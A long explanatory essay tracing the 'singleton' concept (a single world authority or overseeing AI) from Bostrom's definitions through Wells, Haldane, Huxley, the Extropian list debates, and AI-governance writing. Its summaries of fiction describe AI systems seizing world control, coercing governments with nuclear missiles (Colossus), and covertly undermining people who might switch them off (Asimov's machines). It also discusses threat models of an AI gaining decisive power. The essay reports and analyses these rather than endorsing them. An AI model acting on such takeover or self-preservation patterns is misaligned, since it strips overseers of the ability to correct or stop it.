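# The singleton: how the idea of a single world authority or overseeing AI passed from transhumanist writing into governance proposals

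## What a singleton is

In writing about humanity's long-term future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a world government, a dominant machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) set out the concept in *What is a Singleton?*, a short paper that the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed in 2006. He had been using the word on a mailing list since at least 1998. The word has since become common in writing on artificial intelligence (AI), where many authors use it more narrowly than he did.

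### Ideas the concept draws on

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a largely libertarian group within transhumanism. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, such as ageing and the speed of thought. Much of their writing in the 1990s dealt with technologies that did not yet exist, and two of these seemed powerful enough that no one else could challenge whoever had them first.

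One was superintelligence, which Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* defines as an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every field of interest. The definitions cited here differ in how much ability they require, but none mentions ruling anything. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China, requires superiority in "nearly all" cognitive tasks. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the term means superiority at every task, probably over all humans combined, though he did not think there was one standard definition.

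The other was molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build products atom by atom using machines that can also copy themselves. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his book *Engines of Creation*. Such machines could in principle make weapons very quickly, so a state that had them even slightly before its rivals might disarm those rivals before they caught up.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. It is relevant to the singleton because it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Researchers disagree about whether to expect one. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading philosophical defences of rapid self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) allows that superintelligence might arrive slowly, which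 would give states and societies time to adapt.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A single ruling AI makes this problem harder. The blog essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that developers would have to get such a system right on the first attempt, whereas with many comparable AIs they could learn from the failures of the early ones.

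### The two powers and Bostrom's test cases

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world order that has "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In his definition, the agency could prevent "any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and exert "effective control over major features of its domain", such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

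It is possible to have one of the two powers without the other. A small state behind a perfect shield could not be overthrown, but it would lack the second power because it would govern nothing beyond its own borders. A world government that collects taxes and draws borders lacks the first if it could fall to a coup next year. The phrase "major features" is vague, probably necessarily, since a singleton may leave most of life alone and still control the things that matter most. The definition doesn't require permanence, though Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge from arising.

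Any form of regime qualifies if it holds the two powers, including a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Although a singleton is a "single agency", it could contain any number of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could make the decisions.

A friendly superintelligent machine counts as a singleton only if it is so powerful that nobody can threaten its existence or thwart its plans, a condition that later writers tend to forget. Such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background rules about security and otherwise not intervening. Bostrom applies the same condition to what he calls a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. The upload becomes a singleton only when it achieves world domination.

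A self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton even though it has no ruler. Suppose a code tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Even then, it is a singleton only if it prescribes enough to make society as a whole act in a coordinated way toward goals. Rules of hospitality, for example, would not do this even if everyone on Earth observed them.

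Convergence of values is the most doubtful case. If all sufficiently advanced people or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2021), in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on singletons, similarly require only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". But people who share values can still disagree about the facts, or fail to act together because each waits for the others. And if they all believe that one's own family should come first, their shared value makes them rivals. Convergence leads to a singleton only when it also leads to joint action, so it resembles the moral code more closely than it first appears to.

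A world government on Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lie within reach, because it then has rivals at its own level. If the colonies were too far away for either side to affect the other, the same government would be a singleton. The universe could therefore hold many singletons, as long as they were out of causal contact with one another.

What unites so mixed a collection, in Bostrom's view, is an ability to solve global coordination problems, dangerous arms races among them.

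### Near neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as the idea of "all humankind united under one common political authority". The government with colonies in reach fits this description without being a singleton. The moral code, if it worked, would be a singleton but not a government. Political scientists sometimes set a stricter standard. Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, where legitimacy means that the people subject to it regard its rule as right. This excludes despotic empires, so a world dictatorship that rests on fear alone would be a singleton but not a world state in Wendt's sense.

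A hegemonic state dominates or leads the others without replacing them. The United States after the Cold War is the obvious example. In 2006 it accounted for roughly a quarter of the world's output and 46 percent of its military spending, according to Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*. They denied that it was omnipotent, because other powers could contest American forces close to their own homelands, especially where nuclear deterrence came into play, and they expected the imbalance to end eventually. According to India's World, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that American engagement helped China become a great power by about 2017. A singleton would have been able to stop a rival from rising, whether or not it chose to. A singleton could also exist without a hegemon, for example if every country joined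 a world republic by consent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that AI might give a leading state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries in many places, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" on power would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. Only the strategic monopoly comes close to a singleton. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the same threshold in the terms of international relations, as a move from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

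A company with a monopoly on advanced AI would not be a singleton if a government still had authority over it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, within a framework that a government defines. One aim of the proposal is to lower the risk of expropriation. The post *open global investment comparisons and critique* labels variants of the proposal by the number of companies involved, so OGI-1 has just one. A government would write that company's rules and might still be able to seize it. The company could become a singleton only by using its AI to escape or control the states above it. A world dictatorship that relied on informers and ordinary police would also be a singleton, even without an AI company.

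A superintelligence need not be a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a future in which many AIs of varying but roughly equal power compete and cooperate in a more or less stable balance. None of them would be a singleton, even if all were superintelligent. Conversely, a world republic with only human officials, and no machine cleverer than they are, would be a singleton.

The same essay shows how the word's meaning has narrowed, since it uses "singleton" to mean a single AGI that controls everything. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) likewise attributes to Bostrom the idea of a centralised intelligence that dominates all decision-making, and objects that rigid control from the top creates pressure to break it up. That objection may be fair against a rigid machine, but it is much weaker against the world republic, or against a singleton that deliberately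 keeps a variety of societies inside it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) still reproduces the full definition, in a discussion of how a state might neutralise its opponents.

The narrow usage cannot describe a world that has both a singleton and many AIs. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* contrasts the singleton with a world where many AIs trade peacefully under human governments and laws. If those governments had merged into one secure federation, that world would still have many AIs, but it would also have a singleton.

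### Three separate claims

Defining a singleton leaves open whether one will form, whether it would be good, and whether anyone should build one. Later writers often move from one of these questions to the next, even though the arguments involved are quite different.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that "Earth-originating intelligent life will (eventually) form a singleton". He calls the question open but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". Because "eventually" sets no date, no period of history without a singleton could refute the hypothesis.

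His first reason is historical. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have recently added regional alliances and international organisations. He argues that this trend, if extended, points to a singleton. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* as support for the trend. Fukuyama, reviewing the book in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, found Wright surprisingly successful at showing a direction in history. But the direction Fukuyama describes is toward more cooperation on a planetary scale, and states can cooperate much more closely while remaining independent.

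Wendt cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the Earth held 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against fewer than 200 when Wendt wrote. This is a fall by a factor of about 3,000 in about 3,000 years. At the same average rate, going from 200 to one would take roughly another 2,000 years, and the number has recently risen. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members now. Some of the newcomers already existed in 1945, so the comparison exaggerates the increase, but Wendt also acknowledges a rise in the twentieth century, which he attributes to decolonisation. The long trend is decent evidence that political units tend to get larger, but rather weak evidence that the process will end with one unit instead of three or ten.

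An extrapolation also needs a mechanism that would keep the trend going. Wendt offers one in which individuals and states struggle for recognition from each other, while rivalry between states makes weapons steadily more destructive. He thinks only a world state can be stable under both pressures. He guesses that it will come within a century, though his theory does not depend on the date. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that almost everything except death is within the power of human choice, including whether a world state forms.

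Bostrom gives reasons besides the trend to think a singleton may form, though he does not claim that one is inevitable. A single agency might gain a decisive lead through AI or nanotechnology and then keep others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also build gradually, or after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to establish, while widespread cryptography would make a strongly centralised one harder to establish.

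Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, depending on its kind, and his paper lists both advantages and disadvantages. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still dread its coming true. Wendt says explicitly that his theory describes progress in an explanatory sense and makes no moral claim. In the debate about AI, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also separates likelihood from desirability, and calls for more attention to both when considering futures with several powers.

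Even if a singleton would be good, it does not follow that anyone should try to create one. Bostrom warns that trying could be costly and dangerous, especially if one nation tried to impose a singleton by force while others still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent one could also be costly and dangerous in some situations. Someone could even think singletons are bad in general and still want to build one, for fear that somebody worse will build one first.

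That fear most often links the three claims. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* sets out the reasoning that one AI will end up in control, its initial values will decide the future, and so whoever knows how to align it had better win the race. This conclusion also assumes, among other things, that the winner can align the system and that racing leaves enough time to do so. It depends heavily on the forecast that one AI will end up in control. According to the essay, if several AIs can coexist, a developer who finishes a few months late loses little more than some market share.

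## World states and overseeing machines before the word existed

The two things people most often mean by "singleton" were already old ideas when Bostrom began using the word. Political writers had called for a single world authority since before the First World War, chiefly to prevent wars that science kept making more destructive. They mostly assumed that educated people of good will would run it well. From the 1940s, science fiction writers imagined machines that governed everybody. These machines were more than capable of the job, and the problems in the stories usually came from their instructions.

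### World government by experts

The English novelist H. G. Wells probably did more than anyone to popularise the world state. His *A Modern Utopia* (1905) describes a planet-wide state run by a voluntary order of disciplined administrators, the samurai. In *The World Set Free* (1914), a war fought with atomic bombs, which did not yet exist when Wells wrote, frightens the surviving governments into founding a world republic. The route to world government in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) is closer to later ideas about the singleton. After a long war and a plague, airmen and engineers control what is left of the world's transport, and therefore its trade. They use this control to set up a world government that the remaining states cannot resist. It begins as a dictatorship and later gives way, without much violence, to a society that needs little governing. Wells thus assumed that control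 of one key technology could carry a small group to world power and, much less plausibly, that the group would eventually give up that power.

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), a history of transhumanist ideas about world order, names Wells as a significant influence on two British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Both wanted a world government guided by science and expected biology to remove the obstacles to it.

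Haldane, a geneticist, welcomed the League of Nations as a sign that people wanted organisation on a planetary scale. He also saw that a world state would be hard to achieve while nationalism and empires lasted. His solution was to change people. In *Daedalus*, a 1923 lecture, he speculated that selective breeding might one day change human character as quickly as institutions change, and that biologists might be able to engineer the emotions within a century or so. Loyalty to humanity could then replace loyalty to the nation. The danger is that a world government whose scientists had bred its subjects to like it would be very hard to remove.

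Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to emerge in the Soviet Union and other new nations and to lead everyone else. Later, people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and connect their brains electrically, forming a "multiple individual". This resembles Bostrom's case of converging values, except that Bernal's minds are physically connected. Most people would eventually move into space, and the Earth might become a human zoo, so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were in one. The keepers would then control the planet lightly and almost invisibly. Bostrom's friendly machine might govern similarly, though his example does not involve keeping people for observation and experiment.

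The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered Haldane in *Icarus* (1924). He doubted that people would use the new powers kindly, and thought science would mostly make them better at harming one another. He still thought scientific civilisation needed a world government to survive, but he expected it to come by force, perhaps through American domination, and to be cruel at first. His argument relied on the assumption that such a government would become milder with time, rather than on the trust in experts that Haldane and Bernal shared.

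Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of the United Nations agency UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. By then he had been arguing against the nation state for about twenty years. In 1936 he urged his fellow eugenicists to seek an end to national sovereignty, because he thought competition between states was bad for human heredity. In 1938 he signed a call for a democratic world federation under British leadership.

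Huxley made his fullest case for unity after the war, in *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (1946). He argued that human beings progress much faster than other species because they pass on a growing pool of shared ideas, and that several competing pools cannot be as efficient as one. Humanity would therefore advance faster the more it united its traditions, and he thought political unification was the only certain way to unite them. His claim about efficiency is the weak step, because a single pool spreads bad ideas as quickly as good ones, and rival traditions help people find out that they were wrong. Huxley did value variety, and wrote that UNESCO should preserve it in art, culture and the human population itself. But he also wanted a "common outlook" and a common set of purposes for everybody, and did not explain how much disagreement these would allow.

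Huxley seems to have wanted a world state, or something very like one, without expecting to see it, so Bell and Taillandier go too far when they write that he did not dream of one. He thought UNESCO had to envisage world political unity, "whether through a single world government or otherwise", as the only certain means of avoiding war. He wanted its educational programme to familiarise people with the transfer of full sovereignty to a world organisation. But he also called political unity "a remote ideal" and conceded that it lay outside UNESCO's competence.

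### The atomic bomb

Others thought the atomic bomb had made the matter urgent. The physicist Leo Szilard had read *The World Set Free* in 1932, a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and after the war he campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Albert Einstein called publicly for a world government. Russell argued that the United States should use its monopoly on the bomb to press the Soviet Union into joining a world authority, threatening war if necessary. This was his 1924 argument applied to an existing weapon, and it relied on a temporary technological lead.

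The official proposals were narrower. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists wrote for the State Department, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could carry out safer activities under licence. The reasoning was that inspectors who only watched national plants could never be sure what the operators intended. If the authority ran the plants, a government could get the material only by seizing them, which would warn other countries.

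Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing stocks destroyed first. It would not give up its veto, and the plan failed.

The authority would not have been a singleton even if every government had accepted it. It would have governed one technology, left taxes, borders and ordinary armies to the states, and depended on those states to enforce its decisions. But the dispute over the veto shows how hard it is to keep an authority's powers that limited. To reliably punish a great power for building bombs, an authority needs more force than that power has, and it could use that force for much more than regulating uranium.

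### Networks in place of governments

Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who renamed himself FM-2030, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dislike of nations. In *Optimism One* (1970) and *UpWingers* (1973), he predicted that computer networks would automate political, economic and scientific work, allowing everyone on Earth to take part directly in decisions and leaving governments with nothing to do. His group, also called the UpWingers, asked for "instant universal participation" in a brochure.

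FM-2030 did not want to decentralise every decision. Bell and Taillandier report that he also wanted a World Child Center under United Nations sponsorship, where geneticists and other experts would select the cells for future births, and that he thought it primitive to leave such decisions to individuals. Somebody would have had to enforce the center's decisions on parents who disagreed. FM-2030 seems to have assumed that decentralising the machinery would also decentralise power. But a worldwide network whose decisions bind everybody, and which nobody can switch off or leave, would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton even if its inventor did not regard it as a government.

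### Socialists, liberals and their experts

Bell and Taillandier argue that transhumanism moved from socialism to liberalism over the twentieth century while keeping its trust in a scientific or economic elite. They compare three pairs of thinkers: Haldane and Bernal, socialists of the 1920s; Huxley and FM-2030, from the Cold War; and Bostrom and Max More, the founder of the libertarian Extropians, from the period since. Over that time the movement's centre shifted from Britain to the United States, and transhumanists came to expect computing as well as biology to transform humanity. The elite they trusted to lead also changed, from biologists to international officials and futurologists and eventually, in Bell and Taillandier's reading, to a nonhuman authority in Bostrom's singleton.

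The move away from socialism is well supported by the earliest and latest thinkers. Haldane and Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism, and neither More nor Bostrom did. FM-2030, who came between them, is harder to classify. He found capitalists and socialists equally doctrinaire and thought that technology would make private property obsolete, and a libertarian reviewer complained in 1974 about his "outdated socialist economic views". Six prominent men are also a small sample, as Bell and Taillandier more or less acknowledge when they say they are not trying to be exhaustive.

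Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, attributes a similar change to Nazi crimes, which discredited eugenics, and Stalin's tyranny, which showed the dangers of totalitarian utopias. The goal of creating a better world through "a centrally imposed vision" went out of fashion, and optimists put their hopes in space travel, medicine and computers instead. That same year, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom judged the singleton hypothesis more likely true than not. The two positions are somewhat in tension but compatible, because a singleton could develop gradually and leave people free to live as they like.

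The claim about elites fits some versions of the singleton better than others. Bell and Taillandier describe the singleton as an all-powerful rational agent that would coordinate all present and future human values, and they class it as "a form of technocratic internationalism". That fits a superintelligent machine whose designers decide what it should value, and critics of AI safety have since made related complaints about who gets to decide. But a self-enforcing moral code, which Bostrom also counts as a possible singleton, needs no experts. The hope that a better mind in charge would make politics easier has lasted since Bernal, and it belongs specifically to the machine version.

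### How the fictional machines come to power

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robot workers destroy their human creators. A ruling machine instead keeps people alive and takes charge of them.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. They replace the police and the bank tellers, and drive a local seller of simpler machines out of business. Their rule is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they apply it to everything, so nobody may do anything risky. Anyone who remains unhappy is given brain surgery that makes them content. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after another of his discoveries caused a war that destroyed his planet. He made them proof against human interference so that people couldn't misuse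 them, but this also prevents him from correcting his mistake. He attacks the humanoids' home planet with a beam, fails, and undergoes the surgery himself.

The humanoids take power by being better and cheaper than the competition, while the machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which the same magazine printed in June 1950, have power because people already depend on them. In 2052, four great computers run the economies of the Earth's four regions under an elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley. The computers begin to make small errors that damage members of a movement opposed to them, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole and concluded that humanity needs them, so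 they must quietly weaken anyone who might remove them. Byerley keeps his title, but the machines now hold the highest authority.

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the government of a united North America gives a computer irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, believing that an unemotional machine will be safer than a president. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. When the two governments break the connection, each machine launches a missile, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the governments restore it. The arms race ends when the machines agree, without their governments, to rule together, and Colossus announces that it has taken control of the world.

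In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), human researchers open an old archive and wake the Blight, a hostile superintelligence that takes over people, computers and then whole civilisations. The galaxy already contains other superintelligences, called Powers, and the Blight kills one of them. An ancient countermeasure destroys the Blight before it becomes a singleton, but also cuts off countless civilisations from the technology they depended on.

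Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* takes the shortest route to a singleton. A supercomputer that follows Asimov's laws discovers a quirk of physics that lets it rewrite matter at will, and it soon controls everyone's surroundings completely. It makes people immortal and grants nearly every wish. It also destroys distant alien life in case the aliens might ever threaten humanity, which is an extreme form of the power to prevent external threats that Bostrom's definition requires. Prime Intellect still falls when its designer, Lawrence, and a dissatisfied woman named Caroline find an argument that forces it to undo what it has done.

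Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, are the exception in this group because they depict a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain at the top. Very powerful AIs called Minds run the Culture's ships and habitats. This arrangement developed gradually, so no one remembers a seizure of power. The Minds are numerous and sometimes plot against each other, and the Culture has neighbours strong enough to fight it. Life in the Culture might still feel to its human inhabitants much like life under a kindly singleton.

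### What the machines want and what goes wrong

The humanoids, Asimov's computers and Prime Intellect all cause trouble by serving human beings, without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Each has a short rule about preventing harm, enough intelligence to see harm everywhere, and enough power to act on it. Williams writes on the jacket of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* that Lawrence "had not realized how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive".

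Williamson, Asimov and Williams disagree about how bad the result is. Williamson's ending makes comfort horrifying. Asimov leaves the question open, and has Calvin argue that humanity never controlled its own future anyway, because economic forces and the environment always determined it. Her argument overlooks the fact that people had at least elected Byerley, even though they could not vote on forces like the weather. In Williams's novel, people cannot die or fail at anything that matters, and some take up elaborate temporary deaths as a sport.

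Colossus wants peace and gets it by threatening to kill people and sometimes killing them. Jones presents its programmed aim as fairly reasonable and blames the earlier decision to give the machine irreversible control. The Blight wants domination and has no benevolent rule to misread, so the lesson, if there is one, is to leave certain archives closed. In Banks's novels, life within the Culture goes well, except that human beings are no longer needed for anything important. The worst damage happens abroad, as in *Look to Windward* (2000), where the Culture's attempt to improve another society sets off a civil war that kills billions.

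Apart from Banks, these writers assume that a machine can become supreme before anyone has tested it at that level of power, and that its makers cannot easily take the power back. Later arguments about AI use the same two assumptions. The stories are not evidence for either one, since their plots need a machine that people cannot easily switch off.

### Influence and resemblance

In several cases, the dates or the documents rule out treating one of these works as the ancestor of the next.

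*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is the clearest example. In *Technical Background*, Williams traces the story to 1982. He wrote it around 1994 and showed it to a few friends, but the public could not read it until 2002 or 2003. His copyright notice gives the years 1994 and 2002, which fits other accounts of a free online release in 2002, though the blurb for the printed edition gives January 2003. Either date is too late for the novel to have shaped the public debate of the 1990s. Both are also later than 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, described a friendly superintelligence called the Sysop that would act as the operating system of human space. The two machines are very similar, but Yudkowsky could have taken the idea from Williams only if he had seen an unpublished manuscript.

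There is better evidence of influence in the other direction. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a commentary on his own book, Williams explains the machine's failure using recent theories of "Friendliness" that he had not known when he wrote the book. He argues that Asimov's laws do not separate short-term goals from the "supergoals" that define a machine's ethics and its reason for existing. In his view, a system that only has to satisfy immediate human wishes may be adequate for a laboratory demonstration but quite inadequate for something with godlike power. Williams names no theorist, but he uses "Friendliness" and "Seed AI", which were Yudkowsky's terms at the time.

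Asimov's influence is easy to document, though later theorists used him mostly as an example of what not to do. Williams built his plot on the Three Laws, and *Superintelligence* discusses them as the traditional illustration of controlling a machine by explicit rules, an approach Bostrom considers unpromising. This influence comes from the laws and hardly at all from "The Evitable Conflict", the story in which the machines rule.

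The only evidence connecting Williamson and Jones to the theorists is that their ideas are similar. Williamson's humanoids anticipate the worry that an AI might protect people against their will, but the theorists could have reached that worry without reading the story. *Colossus* came out a year after the statistician I. J. Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion, and in the novel Colossus orders the construction of a still more advanced computer. Jones may have read Good, or he may equally have thought that a sequel would need a bigger machine.

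Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after starships in Banks's Culture novels, which shows little more than that he enjoyed the books. Yudkowsky discussed the Culture in a 2008 essay, objecting that the Minds leave humans with no important part to play. He had already been writing about benevolent superintelligence for years, so the essay does not show that Banks gave him the idea.

It is hard to establish which earlier writers influenced Bostrom's idea of the singleton. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* names Haldane, Bernal, Wells and the novelist Olaf Stapledon as forerunners, but only of the wish to improve human beings. Bell and Taillandier, who searched the Extropians' online archive among other sources, make a good case that the singleton belongs to the same family as the earlier world-state projects, but they cite no passage in which Bostrom credits those projects with the idea.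 In *The Doomsday Invention*, the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian (2015) reports that Bostrom told him he had "never been keen on stories that just try to present 'wow' ideas". This is weak evidence against the influence of fiction, because a person can dislike a genre and still absorb its ideas from friends who read it.

Vinge has the best-documented connection, more through an essay than through his novel. In 1993, a year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards, an event he called the Singularity. Later writers on AI do use the novel, sometimes for different purposes. The forum post *varieties of doom* borrows its pack-like group minds to suggest that a superintelligence might recognise similarly built minds as something like kin, a more hopeful idea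 than the novel's Blight. Yudkowsky learned of the Singularity from Vinge, according to the New Statesman (2025), and by his late teens he had joined the message boards where transhumanists were discussing it.

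## How the Extropians argued over the idea

The Extropians' mailing list, which opened in 1991, was probably the most important of these forums. Its founders, Max More and Tom Bell, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 as graduate students in California, and they set up an Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that most self-described Extropians had never met another one and took part only through the list. Hughes was an officer of a rival organisation and disliked the Extropians' politics, but he documents them in detail.

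### A movement against central authority

By the early 1990s More had reduced the movement's beliefs to five principles, the last of which was "spontaneous order". He took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices and customs can coordinate millions of people without anyone planning the result. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that transhumanists wanted technologies powerful enough to change society enormously, so they had to accept some constraints on how they pursued their goals, including respect for spontaneous order.

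The novelist Ayn Rand was the other main influence on the group's politics. A 1995 cover story in The Observer summed up the Extropian future as space travel, immortality, huge pectoral muscles and an end to big government and cellulite.

Some Extropians would have kept a minimal state to run the police and the currency. Most, according to Bell and Taillandier, were anarcho-capitalists, who wanted private firms to sell policing and national defence, and private contracts to protect property. They hoped to build such a society in places that no state controlled. Tom Bell proposed a settlement called Extropia in international waters, which would be "a society based on real consent" and would later join a loose alliance of similar communities. Max More expected the Earth to remain under governments and put his hopes in outer space. Others looked to cyberspace, where encryption might keep governments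 out.

A singleton would close these exits, because nobody could sail or fly beyond its reach. It would also remove the competition that anarcho-capitalists rely on to keep protection firms honest, since a customer who disliked the singleton could not hire a rival. And if Hayek was right that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered through a society, a singleton that tried to plan everything would plan badly.

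The Extropians could not easily dismiss the idea, however, because they expected the technologies that might produce a singleton. Max More had also borrowed his picture of space as a home for many different utopias from a book in which the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that competing protection agencies in one area would tend to give way to a single dominant agency. If that happened across the whole world, the Extropians' own anarcho-capitalism would produce something close to a singleton.

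### The debate of September 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about Vinge's Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea, so he organised a debate. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More, Drexler and I. J. Good. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

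Much of the discussion concerned speed. Yudkowsky had published a calculation in which computers as intelligent as people take two years to double computer speeds. Once they run twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months. These intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), when the calculated speed becomes infinite. Hanson objected that the number of people improving computers had grown greatly over the previous half-century without shortening the doubling time in proportion. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback and did not think it was plausible as it stood.

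Speed affects how much a lead matters, but it does not determine how many powers there will be. Damien Sullivan, another participant, suggested that Western market economies already amounted to a superhuman intelligence, in which companies form, merge and dissolve as tasks require and produce aircraft that no one person fully understands. This was a very Extropian alternative to the singleton, because nobody is in charge of such an intelligence.

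Bostrom's definition appeared on the third day of the open discussion. Yudkowsky had described a scenario in which every superintelligence quickly escapes our universe and leaves the world to humanity, and said that it incorporated Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, replied on 8 September that the phrase could mislead, because a singleton had no competitors outside itself but could choose to contain "a tooth-and-claw ecology".

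He then repeated two of his earlier definitions. A singleton was "a power which does not face any external competition" and whose behaviour "is constrained only by physical nature and by self-imposed standards". The singleton thesis was that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future". He also linked to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on the subject. By the end of the debate the thesis was familiar enough for Mitchell Porter, another list member, to include it in a spoof announcement. The spoof listed facts about the Singularity that Porter had settled by flipping a coin, and the result for the singleton thesis agreed with Bostrom.

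*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), written the year before, contains similar ideas but not the word "singleton". Bostrom suggested that all sufficiently advanced cultures might converge, perhaps because their superintelligent advisers would all reach the same conclusions. He also suggested that history might contain "tracks", courses of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave once it has started along them. In his deliberately silly example, one of two religions takes over the Earth, using drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts, then rebuilds the cosmos to suit its beliefs. The winning religion would be a singleton. Bostrom revised the essay on 19 September 1998, eleven days after his post, so it is hard to say which of these passages date from 1997.

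### What changed between 1998 and 2005

In his 2005 paper *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom changed his definition of a singleton, replacing "a power" with "a world order" that has a single decision-making agency at the top. The new wording makes it easier to count a shared moral code or a convergence of values as a singleton, because a world order is an arrangement among many actors, while "a power" suggests an actor such as a state or a machine.

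The earlier definition requires that the singleton have no external competition, while the later one requires that it be able to prevent threats from both outside and inside. The later definition is more demanding in one respect, because a government could lack rivals through luck and still be unable to stop one from appearing. The mention of internal threats adds less than it seems to. A dictator who has no external competitor but must keep his generals happy also fails the 1998 test, because he is constrained by something other than nature and his own standards.

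In the largest softening of his definition, Bostrom replaced the clause about constraints with a requirement of effective control over "major features" of the singleton's domain, such as taxation. Read literally, the 1998 clause describes a sovereign that only physics and its own "self-imposed standards" can restrain, which was a particularly bad way to introduce the idea to libertarians. The clause is also hard to square with the democratic world republic that Bostrom later gave as an example, unless the voters and courts that restrain such a government count as self-imposed standards. They might, if the singleton is the whole republic and not just its government.

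His point about internal variety survived with a gentler illustration. The tooth-and-claw ecology became a liberal democracy.

The forecast changed more than the definition. In 1998 Bostrom predicted that a permanent singleton would form in the "non-distant future". By 2005 he predicted that one would form "(eventually)" and treated permanence as only a possibility. The early date probably reflected his expectations about AI, since in *Predictions from Philosophy?* he put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50 percent. He gave no reason for dropping the early date. The change made the claim easier to defend but much less urgent. People now alive may decide what a permanent singleton will be like for the rest of history if it forms soon, but they may have no influence over one that forms eventually.

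It is less clear that Bostrom himself became more cautious. In September 1998 he described the thesis without saying how likely he thought it was, but in 2005 he called the hypothesis more likely true than not. The change from "thesis" to "hypothesis" doesn't show caution either, because he was already writing "singleton hypothesis" on the list in November 1998.

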